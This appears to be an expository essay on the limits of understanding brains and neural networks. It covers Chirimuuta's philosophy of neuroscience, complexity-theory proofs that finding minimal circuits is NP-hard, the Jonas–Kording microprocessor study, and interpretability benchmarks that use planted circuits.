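Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), applies a related idea to neuroscience. The brain has a huge number of varied, changing parts and shows order at many scales, so no single level is the obvious one to study. She argues that neuroscientists cope by simplifying the brain in both their models and their experiments. They describe its activity with mathematics, reduce it to basic elements, or compare it to something better understood, such as a computer.

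Chirimuuta's case studies show how this can mislead. Around 1900, many researchers thought they could explain the whole brain in terms of reflexes like the knee jerk, which connects a sensation directly to a movement. Critics objected that this grossly underestimated the brain's complexity, and researchers eventually turned to comparing the brain with a computer instead. Later researchers described "simple cells" in the visual cortex that seemed to respond to fixed features of an image. Burnston (2024) recounts in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted* that critics complained the evidence came mainly from animals that were anaesthetised or not behaving.

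Chirimuuta concludes that most results about the neural basis of cognition strictly hold only under controlled laboratory conditions. She compares them to the results physicists would have if they had studied only objects falling in a vacuum, which would not help someone watching things float and glide through the air, though she doesn't think neuroscience is in quite so bad a position. She thinks investigators partly create the simple patterns they find. She calls her view haptic realism because it likens science to learning about an object by handling it.

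A model of simple cells may correctly answer what-if questions about how a cell in an anaesthetised cat would respond to a new image, but fail when the cat is awake and hunting. This failure limits the model's range without making it false within that range. Researchers can also widen the range, and Chirimuuta describes newer work on the visual cortex that uses more natural behaviour to capture more of its complexity. Her examples are good evidence that neuroscientists have repeatedly mistaken a convenient simplification for the whole, but weaker evidence that they always will.

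*Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted* (Haueis, 2026) reports several replies to the book. The philosopher Zoe Drayson argues that a true theory may be highly convoluted, so the brain's irregularity is no reason to doubt that science can describe it as it is. She adds that scientists who learn about the brain by interfering with it for practical purposes may still gain knowledge of something independent of them. Burnston objects that Chirimuuta makes the search for mechanisms sound more rigid than it is, because researchers can divide a system into parts to some degree and use a different division when the context changes.

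Zed Adams and Jake Browning found an argument in Chirimuuta's book that, if sound, would rule out even a working copy of a brain in a computer. The argument is that processes inside neurons, including the effects of chemical signals, are too intertwined for any digital system to emulate. Adams and Browning asked whether Chirimuuta endorses this argument or a different one, about how little energy brains use.

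### Understanding with a computer

Neuroscientists increasingly use trained networks to model the brain, and these models are often accurate but hard to understand. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists give up understanding to get this accuracy. She compares two ways of inferring an arm's movement from activity in the motor cortex. The population vector algorithm, from 1986, gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds the directions together, giving more weight to neurons that fire more. Its assumptions are partly false, but it is easy to see how it works. A trained network from 2012 predicts accurately but is opaque, and its equations, written out in full, would contain far more terms than the older model's. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* raises the same worry, that researchers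 can now understand neither the brain nor their model of it.

Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that understanding a model differs from using it to understand something else, a distinction Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also draw. Researchers may learn more about the brain from a difficult model than from an easy one, provided they can interpret it. Crook and Kästner give two reasons why trained networks are hard to understand. Training produces a network without an explanation of it, which later analysis may supply. The explanation may also turn out to be complicated, and no method of analysis can change that. They think this complexity need not matter much, because scientists draw on many sources to understand a phenomenon and no single model has to be simple.

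Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen go further and question whether the one who understands has to be an unaided human. If the test of understanding is making correct inferences, a person and a computer tested as a unit may pass where the person alone would fail. Even brute-force computation could then contribute to understanding, although only the person could have the feeling of understanding.

This test may make understanding too easy, because anyone who could alter a copied network and run it again would count as understanding it completely. That would remove Lillicrap and Kording's puzzle without explaining how the network recognises a cat. Crook and Kästner use a stricter test, which includes being able to make rough predictions without exact calculation. A pair that has to run a simulation for every question would fail it.

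The pair's abilities also depend on which questions it can put to the computer. It can easily find out what would happen if a certain weight doubled. But before it can find out what would happen if the network stopped using the shape of the ears to recognise cats, someone has to discover whether the network uses ears at all and which of its activations carry that information. People can use a working copy to answer questions only about the variables they already know how to change, and much of the work of analysis is finding better variables.

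A research community could also understand a system that no single investigator can. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory of the individual brain to science as a whole, and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of individual scientists' contributions. No engineer knows every part of an airliner in detail, but because the airliner is modular, the engine and wing specialists can each answer questions about their own part and exchange a few facts about how the parts meet. With a system as entangled as Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen's can-collecting robot, a specialist in one rule would have to consult nearly everyone else before answering anything. Dividing the labour therefore helps least with the systems that are hardest to understand. A computer that runs the whole system at once does not have this problem.

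If no single person grasps an account, there may be nobody who feels they understand it, but losing that feeling matters little in itself. Ylikoski's examples show that people can feel they understand something without being able to make inferences about it, and Vlerick and Boudry point out that astronomers once had a good grasp of Ptolemy's false theory that the sun goes round the earth. Losing the ability to make inferences unaided is more serious. An engineer who knows roughly what a bridge should weigh will notice if a computer's answer is ten times too high. Without such expectations, people may not notice a mistake in the software until someone tests its predictions against the real system. They may also fail to ask an important question because they don't realise the answer would be surprising.

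### People and machines studying artificial networks

Rosenberg's argument applies to artificial networks almost unchanged. Gradient descent, like natural selection, favours whatever performs well, regardless of its structure, so networks that do the same task may work differently inside. A general theory of how networks recognise cats could therefore have to cover a long list of different structures, as a general theory of wings would. Dupré's objection is much weaker for networks, because programmers specify the rules that determine what a network does, so nobody has to take them on faith.

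Hayek's argument would apply only to a network at least as complex as the human brain studying it, so it does not rule out analysing ARC's network of ten weights.

Cognitive closure gives little reason to think that people cannot explain a network's behaviour. Vlerick and Boudry report that in later work McGinn described human understanding as combining basic elements according to lawlike rules, and argued that consciousness does not fit this pattern. An artificial network's computations fit the pattern exactly. If a network were conscious, people might be unable to explain why, but they could still work out how it produced its answers.

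Only part of Chirimuuta's argument carries over to artificial networks. Researchers can observe a whole network at work, so they do not need an equivalent of the anaesthetised animal. They still have to choose which inputs to try and which details to ignore, and a description that fits those inputs may fail on others. Burnston objects that she assumes deep networks are unintelligible, despite many attempts to find simpler descriptions of them. Crook and Kästner's reply to her is less reassuring when people want to understand the network itself. Neuroscientists can tolerate a model they only partly understand if they learn about the brain from it, but someone who wants to know why a language model gave a certain answer has to understand that model.

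A more capable machine investigator would escape several of these limits. It might handle Rosenberg's long lists, and Hayek said that a more complex brain could explain ours, though not itself. McGinn defines closure relative to a type of mind, so a machine that formed concepts differently might not share our limits. But intelligence would not make up for missing measurements. If neuroscientists had recorded a brain only under anaesthesia, the machine would need new experiments to find out what the brain does when awake.

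## Theorems on the cost of finding circuits

Even an investigator who could measure every connection in a network, silence any unit and form any concept might fail to find the part that produces a behaviour, because the search could take too long. Since 2019, researchers have used computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory are needed to solve problems, to prove that many versions of this search are hard. Their proofs cover every possible method, so a more intelligent investigator, human or machine, would face the same limit.

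Even a network of 100 units has about 1.3 × 10^30 subsets, far too many to test one by one, but a faster method might exist. *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (Ramaswamy, 2019) gives the example of road maps, where the number of possible routes between two towns can grow exponentially with the number of towns. A standard algorithm still finds the shortest route in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of towns. To show that finding circuits is hard, someone has to prove that no similarly efficient algorithm exists for it.

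### Hardness, parameters and approximation

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n. If n is 100, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 1.3 × 10^30.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A large sudoku, for example, may be hard to fill in, but anyone can quickly check a completed grid. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists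 believe that none exists. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

Researchers prove that a new problem is NP-hard with a reduction, a fast procedure for turning any case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one.

An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if the difficulty comes from some feature that stays small in practice. Suppose a search takes 2^k × n steps, where n is the number of units in a network and k is the number of layers. A network with 1,000 units and ten layers would take about a million steps, which a computer can do in a moment. Computer scientists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable with respect to k. If the search took n^k steps, the same network would take 10^30 steps. Problems that are "W[1]-hard" with respect to k are not fixed-parameter tractable with respect to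 k, unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

Investigators might also accept a circuit with a few more units than the smallest one, or a method that occasionally gives the wrong result. Whether even this kind of approximation is possible in polynomial time varies from one NP-hard problem to another.

### From nervous systems to artificial networks

Ramaswamy considered an animal performing a task, such as recognising a smell, and an experimenter who can silence or stimulate any neurons and then see whether the animal still performs it. Choosing the experiments amounts to running an algorithm, since each result can determine what to try next. Ramaswamy posed six questions that a comprehensive understanding should let someone answer quickly. One is which neurons form the smallest set that can produce the behaviour when all the others are silent. Another is which neurons belong to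 every set that can produce it.

Unless P = NP, no general method can answer any of the six questions with a manageable number of experiments. This holds even if the experimenter already has the connectome or an exact simulation of the nervous system. Ramaswamy states that the number of experiments must grow exponentially, but that is slightly too strong. P ≠ NP implies only that the number grows faster than any polynomial, and proving exponential growth requires a stronger conjecture.

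Experiments on living animals run out of time much sooner. Most of the species Ramaswamy compared have more neurons than there are seconds in their average lifespan. A person lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so testing one of the brain's 86 billion neurons every second would take more than 30 lifetimes. This limit does not apply to artificial networks, which researchers can copy and run as often as they like.

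In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) considered an investigator who has a network, a stimulus, a behaviour and a method of systematic experimentation, and wants to know which circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. They proved that the task remains hard even with a complete map of the network and unlimited ability to observe and disturb it, and that approximating the answer is also hard. Like Ramaswamy, they worked with abstract biological networks, so their proofs did not settle whether the task is also hard in artificial ones.

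Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, took that step. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks whose units are arranged in layers, each passing its results to the next. They wanted to test a hope they call folklore in the cognitive sciences, that reverse-engineering an artificial network will be a shortcut to theories of the mind because researchers can see and change everything in it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the work to many more questions about circuits. The results also matter for language models, because most are transformers, which contain multilayer perceptrons.

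### Finding a triangle by finding a circuit

The local version of the minimum sufficient circuit problem is to decide, given a network, an input and a number u, whether the network contains a circuit of at most u units that still gives the network's output on that input when all the other units are deleted. In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every possible input.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions are NP-hard by reducing a problem called CLIQUE to each. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. If the vertices are people and the edges are friendships, the problem is to decide whether there are k people who are all friends with one another.

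Take a graph with four vertices, A, B, C and D, and the edges AB, AC, BC and CD. It consists of a triangle, ABC, and one extra edge. To ask whether it contains a clique of three, the reduction builds a network with four layers:

- One input unit, which sends a 1 to every unit in the next layer.
- Four vertex units, one each for A, B, C and D, which pass the 1 on.
- Four edge units, each of which adds the signals from the two vertices it joins and subtracts 1. An edge unit is therefore on only if both its vertex units are present.
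- One output unit, which adds the signals from the edge units, subtracts 2, and answers yes if the result is above zero.

The whole network has ten units. All four edge units are on, so the output unit gets 4 − 2 = 2 and outputs yes.

A smaller circuit that still answers yes must keep the input unit, the output unit and at least three working edge units, each with both of its vertex units. The triangle's three edges share just three vertices, so deleting the units for D and CD leaves the smallest such circuit, which has eight units.

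Suppose the graph has an edge BD instead of BC. The four edges then form a square with no triangle. The network still has ten units and outputs yes, but any three sides of a square touch all four corners. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has nine units: three edge units, four vertex units, the input and the output. A sufficient circuit of eight units exists exactly when the graph has a triangle.

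The same construction turns any graph with V vertices and E edges into a network of V + E + 2 units. The network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exactly when the graph has a clique of size k. Cliques are easy to find in a small graph, but there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 vertices from 1,000. A fast, general method for finding the smallest sufficient circuit would also find cliques quickly, and computer scientists do not believe that such a method exists.

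The construction also shows why keeping networks shallow doesn't help. The network has four layers, one input unit, one output unit and no weight larger than 1, however large the graph is. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard when these features are small, and even when the requested circuit is small. Limiting both the depth and the width of a network makes the search manageable, but only because it limits the size of the whole network.

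In earlier work, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied questions about a model's inputs, such as how few features of a rejected paper would have to change for an automatic system to accept it. This question is solvable in polynomial time for linear models and decision trees, but NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. They also found some questions to be harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, and took this as theoretical evidence that shallow networks are more interpretable. Adolfi and colleagues later showed that another of these questions, finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a decision, is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

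### Other questions and approximate answers

The local version of the sufficient circuit problem is NP-complete, so finding a small circuit may be hard, but checking one is easy because it only requires running the circuit and the network on the input and comparing the results. Researchers can also translate the local problem into satisfiability, a standard problem in logic, and use existing solvers that often work well in practice.

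The global version is harder because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. If a network has 100 inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs on which the circuit's output might differ from the network's. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the global version is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains questions of the form "is there a circuit that gives the same output as the network for every input?" Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class are outside NP. If so, the global version can't be quickly translated into satisfiability.

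Similar results hold for other questions about circuits. Finding a small set of units whose ablation changes the output is NP-hard, and so is finding a small set that controls the output through patching. Patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different input. Testing one ablation takes only a single run of the altered network, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible sets.

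Adolfi and colleagues also found that none of the approximation schemes they studied works for the smallest sufficient circuit. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. Some other NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms that get within any chosen percentage of the optimum, with smaller errors taking more time, but this problem does not. Under standard conjectures, the results also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail or run for too long. They do not by themselves rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as the smallest, which might be good enough for many purposes.

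Some questions turned out to be easy. An algorithm can quickly find the units that respond strongly to every picture in one set, such as cats, and weakly to every picture in another. It can also check whether a behaviour persists when any combination of units from a short list is removed. A list of 20 units has about a million combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all.

### Circuits that pass a test and fail elsewhere

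Researchers usually judge a circuit by comparing it with the full network on a dataset, which is a local test. A toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows that such a test can mislead badly. The network has six units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Unit 1 copies x₂, and units 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Units 4 and 5 are on when x₁ and x₂ differ, and unit 6 is always off. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units are on. Units 2 and 3 cancel out, and so do 4 and 5, so the output always equals x₂.

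If x₁ is 0 throughout the dataset, unit 4 alone matches the network every time, because x₁ and x₂ then differ exactly when x₂ is 1. A researcher might conclude that unit 4 is the circuit, but it gives the wrong answer whenever x₁ is 1.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured a gap of this kind in a classifier that reads handwritten digits by dividing each image into 16 blocks and recording one of four values for each block. Keeping 11 blocks was enough to recover all the classifier's decisions on 510 held-out test images, but 15 were necessary to recover them on all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations of values. For each of the four additional blocks, a pair of inputs shows why the classifier needs it. These blocks are inputs rather than internal units, but a circuit that is sufficient on test data may likewise be insufficient on all possible inputs.

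Adolfi and colleagues argue that circuits so often seem faithful on a dataset and then fail elsewhere partly because the local and global problems differ in difficulty. The failures can be explained without a theorem, since any finite test can miss something. But if the usual conjectures are true, the theorem rules out any fast, general method for finding small circuits that are guaranteed to work everywhere. Researchers who want a fast method have to accept a weaker guarantee or rely on a special feature of the network.

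A circuit may not need to work on every possible input. Most of the 4.3 billion possible inputs to Simas's classifier look nothing like digits, and a what-if account can be full over a limited range, as Hooke's law is for a spring. For an image classifier that is only given digits, a guarantee covering realistic images might be enough. A suitable range is harder to set for a language model, because people can type anything into it.

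### Circuits that are easy to find

Investigators can make the search much easier by looking for a quasi-minimal circuit instead of a minimal one. In a minimal circuit, every unit is a breaking point, meaning the circuit stops working if that unit is removed. A quasi-minimal circuit only has to contain one known breaking point, and may include any number of unnecessary units.

To find one, an investigator puts the units in some order and imagines deleting them one after another. The network works with no units deleted and fails with all of them deleted, so at some point in the order, deleting one more unit must break it. The investigator tests the network with the first half of the units deleted. If it still works, there is such a point later in the order, and if it fails, there is one earlier. Repeatedly halving the remaining range soon locates one. Ramaswamy, who introduced this idea for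 nervous systems, calculated that a brain with 100 billion neurons would need only about 40 experiments.

The result depends heavily on the order of deletion. In the ten-unit network built from the triangle, if the investigator deletes D first, then CD, then A, the search takes three tests and returns the eight-unit circuit, with A as its breaking point. If the order instead starts with A, B, C and D, the search also takes three tests but returns all ten units. It correctly identifies A as a breaking point but doesn't show that D and CD are unnecessary.

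Adolfi and colleagues think that this explains the mixed record of current methods. One widely used algorithm goes through a network's components and removes each one if this barely changes the network's behaviour. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard versions of the problem, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can serve some of the purposes of a minimal circuit, such as reproducing a behaviour in isolation, while containing many irrelevant components.

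Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to illustrate two grades of circuit between quasi-minimal circuits and the smallest possible one. Units 1, 2 and 3 together give the right output, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But units 2 and 3 cancel out, so removing both leaves unit 1, which works by itself. Units 2 and 4 form a better circuit, since it stops working if either or both are removed, but it is still twice as large as necessary. The example also shows that quite different circuits can account for the same network.

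### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues also developed a way to guarantee that a circuit works across a whole region of inputs. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a region. They joined a network to a copy of a proposed circuit so that both received the same input, then ran the verifier to check whether their outputs ever differed by more than a set amount. The regions were small neighbourhoods around sample images, so the guarantee covers infinitely many inputs but far from all of them.

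They tried this on four image-recognition tasks and compared it with the usual method of testing a circuit on samples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the usual method found circuits with an average of 16 components in about a quarter of a second, but fewer than half of them worked throughout the surrounding region. The circuits found with the verifier always worked and were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components, but each took about 50 minutes to find. On the other three tasks, between 10 and 28 per cent of the circuits found by the usual method worked throughout the region.

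The researchers could sometimes also prove that a circuit was the smallest possible. They looked for blocking sets, small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection that includes a member of every blocking set therefore cannot be larger than the smallest working circuit. Finding this collection is itself NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it. In some runs, the circuit the researchers had already found was the same size as the collection, so no smaller circuit could work.

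This is a useful reply to the theorems because it shows that researchers can sometimes solve the hard version of the problem on trained networks. But the networks were small, the circuits had at most a few dozen components, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Their results do not show how fast the computation needed would grow in a large language model.

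### How far the theorems limit analysis

These worst-case theorems show that no fast method works for every network, but they leave open whether most networks, or trained ones, are hard to analyse. The triangle network has hand-chosen weights that encode a graph, and training might rarely produce anything like it. Engineers regularly solve large instances of NP-hard problems because the instances they meet have structure that makes them easier.

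Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that are unfaithful or too large. This could be because the problem is hard in practice or because the methods are poor. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know the smallest circuits in many trained networks and how much work it takes to find them. Hadad and colleagues have made a start on this by calculating lower bounds.

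A highly redundant network would be easier to search in one way, because it would contain more circuits to find. But an investigator who found one could not be sure that the network normally used it.

Understanding a network is also different from finding its smallest circuit. The triangle network counts the edges whose vertices are both present and answers yes if there are at least three. That explanation is complete, and it would be just as short if the graph had a million vertices and the output unit needed more edges. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit in that larger network, however, could be beyond any computer. Conversely, someone might find the smallest circuit and have no idea how it works.

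The theorems therefore count most directly against analyses that must identify the smallest set of parts responsible for a behaviour. They do not rule out making a working copy and running it to see what particular changes would do, or making a mechanistic estimate, which needs no list of essential units.

The proofs don't depend on how a network came about, so they apply equally to designed networks. Even so, a system's history may affect how hard it is to analyse. Simas shows that when a compact circuit computes a system's responses, it can be very hard to prove that the system doesn't need one of its inputs. A single pair of cases is enough to show that the input is needed, but proving that it isn't means ruling out every such pair. A designer who built the responses from certain inputs already knows that the others are unnecessary and can explain why. Known structure can also help. Simas's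 digit classifier was a decision tree, which divides the possible inputs into blocks and gives every input in a block the same decision, so Simas could compare blocks instead of checking 4.3 billion inputs individually. Evolved and trained systems come without a designer's reasons, and an investigator has to discover any useful structure.

### Minds that are cheap to run

These results concern how hard it is to find circuits, which is a separate question from how much computation minds themselves perform. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, who worked with Adolfi on the proofs about biological networks, is known for the tractable cognition thesis. According to this thesis, a theory of a mental ability must describe something that a person could compute with realistic resources, because people have limited time and brainpower. For example, a theory on which people always find the shortest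 route around any number of shops would require them to solve an NP-hard problem. It is more plausible that they find it only when there are a few shops, or that they settle for a reasonably short route. Van Rooij favours fixed-parameter tractability as the test, since people may cope with a problem that is hard in general if the difficult part stays small.

A mind that takes little computation to run can still take a lot to analyse. A multilayer perceptron with a million connections needs about a million multiplications to produce an output, however hard it may be to find its smallest sufficient circuit. Conversely, a program that opens a safe by trying every combination is easy to explain but could run for centuries.

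The tractable cognition thesis may help investigators by ruling out theories that require too much computation. That still leaves an enormous number of mechanisms that a brain could feasibly run, and choosing between them is itself a search problem. Adolfi and colleagues cite work suggesting that scientists who start from theories of what the mind does, rather than from its circuits, face similar barriers.

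## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Investigators can test a method of analysis on a system that somebody already understands and compare the result with the right answer. They cannot do this with brains, because nobody knows the right answer. Scientists have instead used a radio, a computer chip and artificial networks built around known algorithms. They had complete access to the chip and the networks, so missing data cannot explain what they failed to find there.

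### A radio and a chip

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined how his colleagues would try to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would obtain a large supply of identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happened. Someone would discover that the music stops without a certain wire, and that the wire leads to a long metal object, which would become known as the Most Important Component. A rival would find that some radios need a graphite object instead. Eventually somebody would find the switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (The two objects are presumably aerials.)

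With a full catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of removing them, the biologists could replace a burnt-out component. They would probably fail if several components were out of tune, since tuning changes neither a component's appearance nor its connections. Lazebnik thought an engineer would succeed because engineers have a formal, quantitative language for circuits, which lets them recognise a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen.

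*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017; preprint 2016) describes a real test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). With this wiring map, or connectome, programmers could simulate the voltage on every wire accurately enough to run old video games.

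Jonas and Kording simulated a chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each, and treated the three games as if they were behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the chip only started each game and drew the pictures.

Engineering students learn that such a chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit. This unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

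### What the methods of neuroscience returned

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording started with the chip's wiring. They used an algorithm they had developed to find types of neuron in a connectome, and it sorted the transistors around three registers into groups by their connections. Some groups matched real roles. One contained transistors that store values in time with the chip's clock, and another controlled the exchange of data between the registers and the rest of the chip. Physically, however, the chip has only one type of transistor, and nobody could have worked out from the groups how it carries out an instruction.

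Next, they disabled every transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist who got this result from an animal might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors". Suppose that disabling one of them makes an adder always carry a 1 into a certain column. A game will then fail to start if it needs a sum that should have no carry there, and start normally otherwise. If only Donkey Kong needs such a sum before its first frame, the transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong. But it helps add numbers for any program, and a fourth game might fail without it too. The experiment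 shows that Donkey Kong won't start without the transistor, but gives no basis for predicting what would happen to another game. A correct answer would describe the operation that the transistor contributes to, where the inputs come from, and where the result goes.

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its activity varies with some feature of the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five whose curves they published is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because the chip's operations and the picture both change between stages of a game.

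The correlations between transistors were similarly misleading. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, as if each transistor acted independently. But a model that assumed independence was very poor at predicting how often many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often hope it will reveal how neurons interact, but it also appears in the chip, where the interactions are very simple.

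Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity in five regions of the chip, much as an electrode or a brain scanner averages over many neurons. Each region had its own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it. They then used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another, to infer which regions influence which. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

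The last method was dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals with a few. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they already knew. Some patterns closely followed the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it. This was the most accurate result, since both signals are real and important. But knowing that a chip has a clock is not enough to explain how it adds, and the researchers could identify the patterns only because they already had the list of signals.

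### Whether the test was fair

Jonas and Kording accept that a chip is very unlike a brain. A small team designed it over a few years, its parts are either on or off, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They therefore advise caution in generalising from one to the other, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has far fewer modules than a brain and only one type of component, it behaves exactly the same way every time, and experimenters can do whatever they like to it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

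That reply is only partly convincing, because a system can be simpler than a brain and still be less suited to these methods. The chip is a general-purpose machine, and the games are programs stored outside it. Its wiring would be the same if Donkey Kong had never existed, so nobody could explain the game without also reading the program. In a brain, learning changes the connections, and a neuron might really become specific to one behaviour.

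Studying the wiring has also worked better in at least one brain. In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) describe how researchers divided the Dm3 neurons in the fruit fly's visual system into three types according to their connections. The researchers predicted from the wiring alone that these neurons belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and recordings from living flies later confirmed it. They already knew a great deal about vision in flies, whereas the algorithm that sorted the chip's transistors had no information about what a processor is for.

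Another objection is that Jonas and Kording left out many methods. They describe their tools as classic ones taught to graduate students, and accept that newer ones might reveal more. They also did not follow up puzzling results with further experiments, as a working neuroscientist would. Running a fourth game might have shown that some "Donkey Kong transistors" were not specific to Donkey Kong. They had one available, Asteroids, but dropped it because it did not reliably produce a picture.

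Jonas and Kording agree that better experiments would have helped. Disabling transistors would be far more informative if the experimenters could choose exactly which instructions the chip was running at the time. If the chip were only adding, for example, the transistors it needed would mostly be those involved in addition. Better theories would help too, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. Jonas and Kording conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they currently use.

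The study is therefore not evidence that some systems lack a full analysis, since this chip has one short enough to teach to undergraduates. The researchers had an excellent working copy of the chip in the simulation and all the data they could use, but their methods still brought them hardly any closer to the textbook account. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single cells, suggests that the study of gene regulation is in a similar position, with many observations but often no satisfying account of the mechanism.

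### Networks with planted algorithms

AI researchers can run the same kind of test on a network if they know in advance which algorithm it uses. One way to ensure this is to write the algorithm in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and then use software called Tracr to convert the program into a transformer's weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the resulting network contains only the components that the program needs, and that its attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text, is all-or-nothing. This makes it quite unlike a trained network, so a method might work on it and fail on a trained one.

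The benchmark *InterpBench* (2024) offers more realistic cases. Its creators began with a converted program and trained a new transformer to perform the same computation in corresponding parts. During training, they replaced some activations with those from other inputs and adjusted the weights until the output changed as it would have in the original program. The finished network's weights are more like those of an ordinary trained network, but it still contains a known circuit.

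On the planted circuits, where the correct answers were known, ACDC, a widely used method that prunes connections one at a time, clearly outperformed a rival, subnetwork probing. Earlier researchers had compared the two mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and had seen no significant difference.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with a planted circuit for a simple language task to test methods for finding circuits. The network reads that John and Mary went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and has to answer "Mary". Each method gives every connection a score for importance. *MIB* then measures how often a connection in the circuit outscores one outside it, so a perfect method would get 1 and guessing about 0.5. The best method, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, got 0.81, and a set of random scores got 0.44.

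A method that measured the effect of each connection exactly, by changing it and running the network, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections separately, which may be a poor guide to what happens when many are missing at once. For example, if either of two connections can do a job alone, removing one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant. Even perfect measurements of every part would then not reveal the circuit unless someone also tested combinations, and circuit search is computationally hard because there are so many combinations. In a competition based on this benchmark, it helped to combine several methods and to ignore components whose contribution was unstable, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

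The most recent results appear much better. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods and two new ones on 16 transformers with planted circuits, the largest of which had 1,520 connections between components. The best methods had median scores of about 0.95 on the measure that *MIB* used.

This measure can overstate accuracy when the circuit is a small part of the network. The median circuit contained only 5.7 per cent of the connections. Suppose 57 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit. With a score of 0.95, a typical connection in the circuit outranks 95 per cent of the other 943, but about 47 connections outside the circuit still rank above it. The top 57 could therefore include many connections that are not in the circuit.

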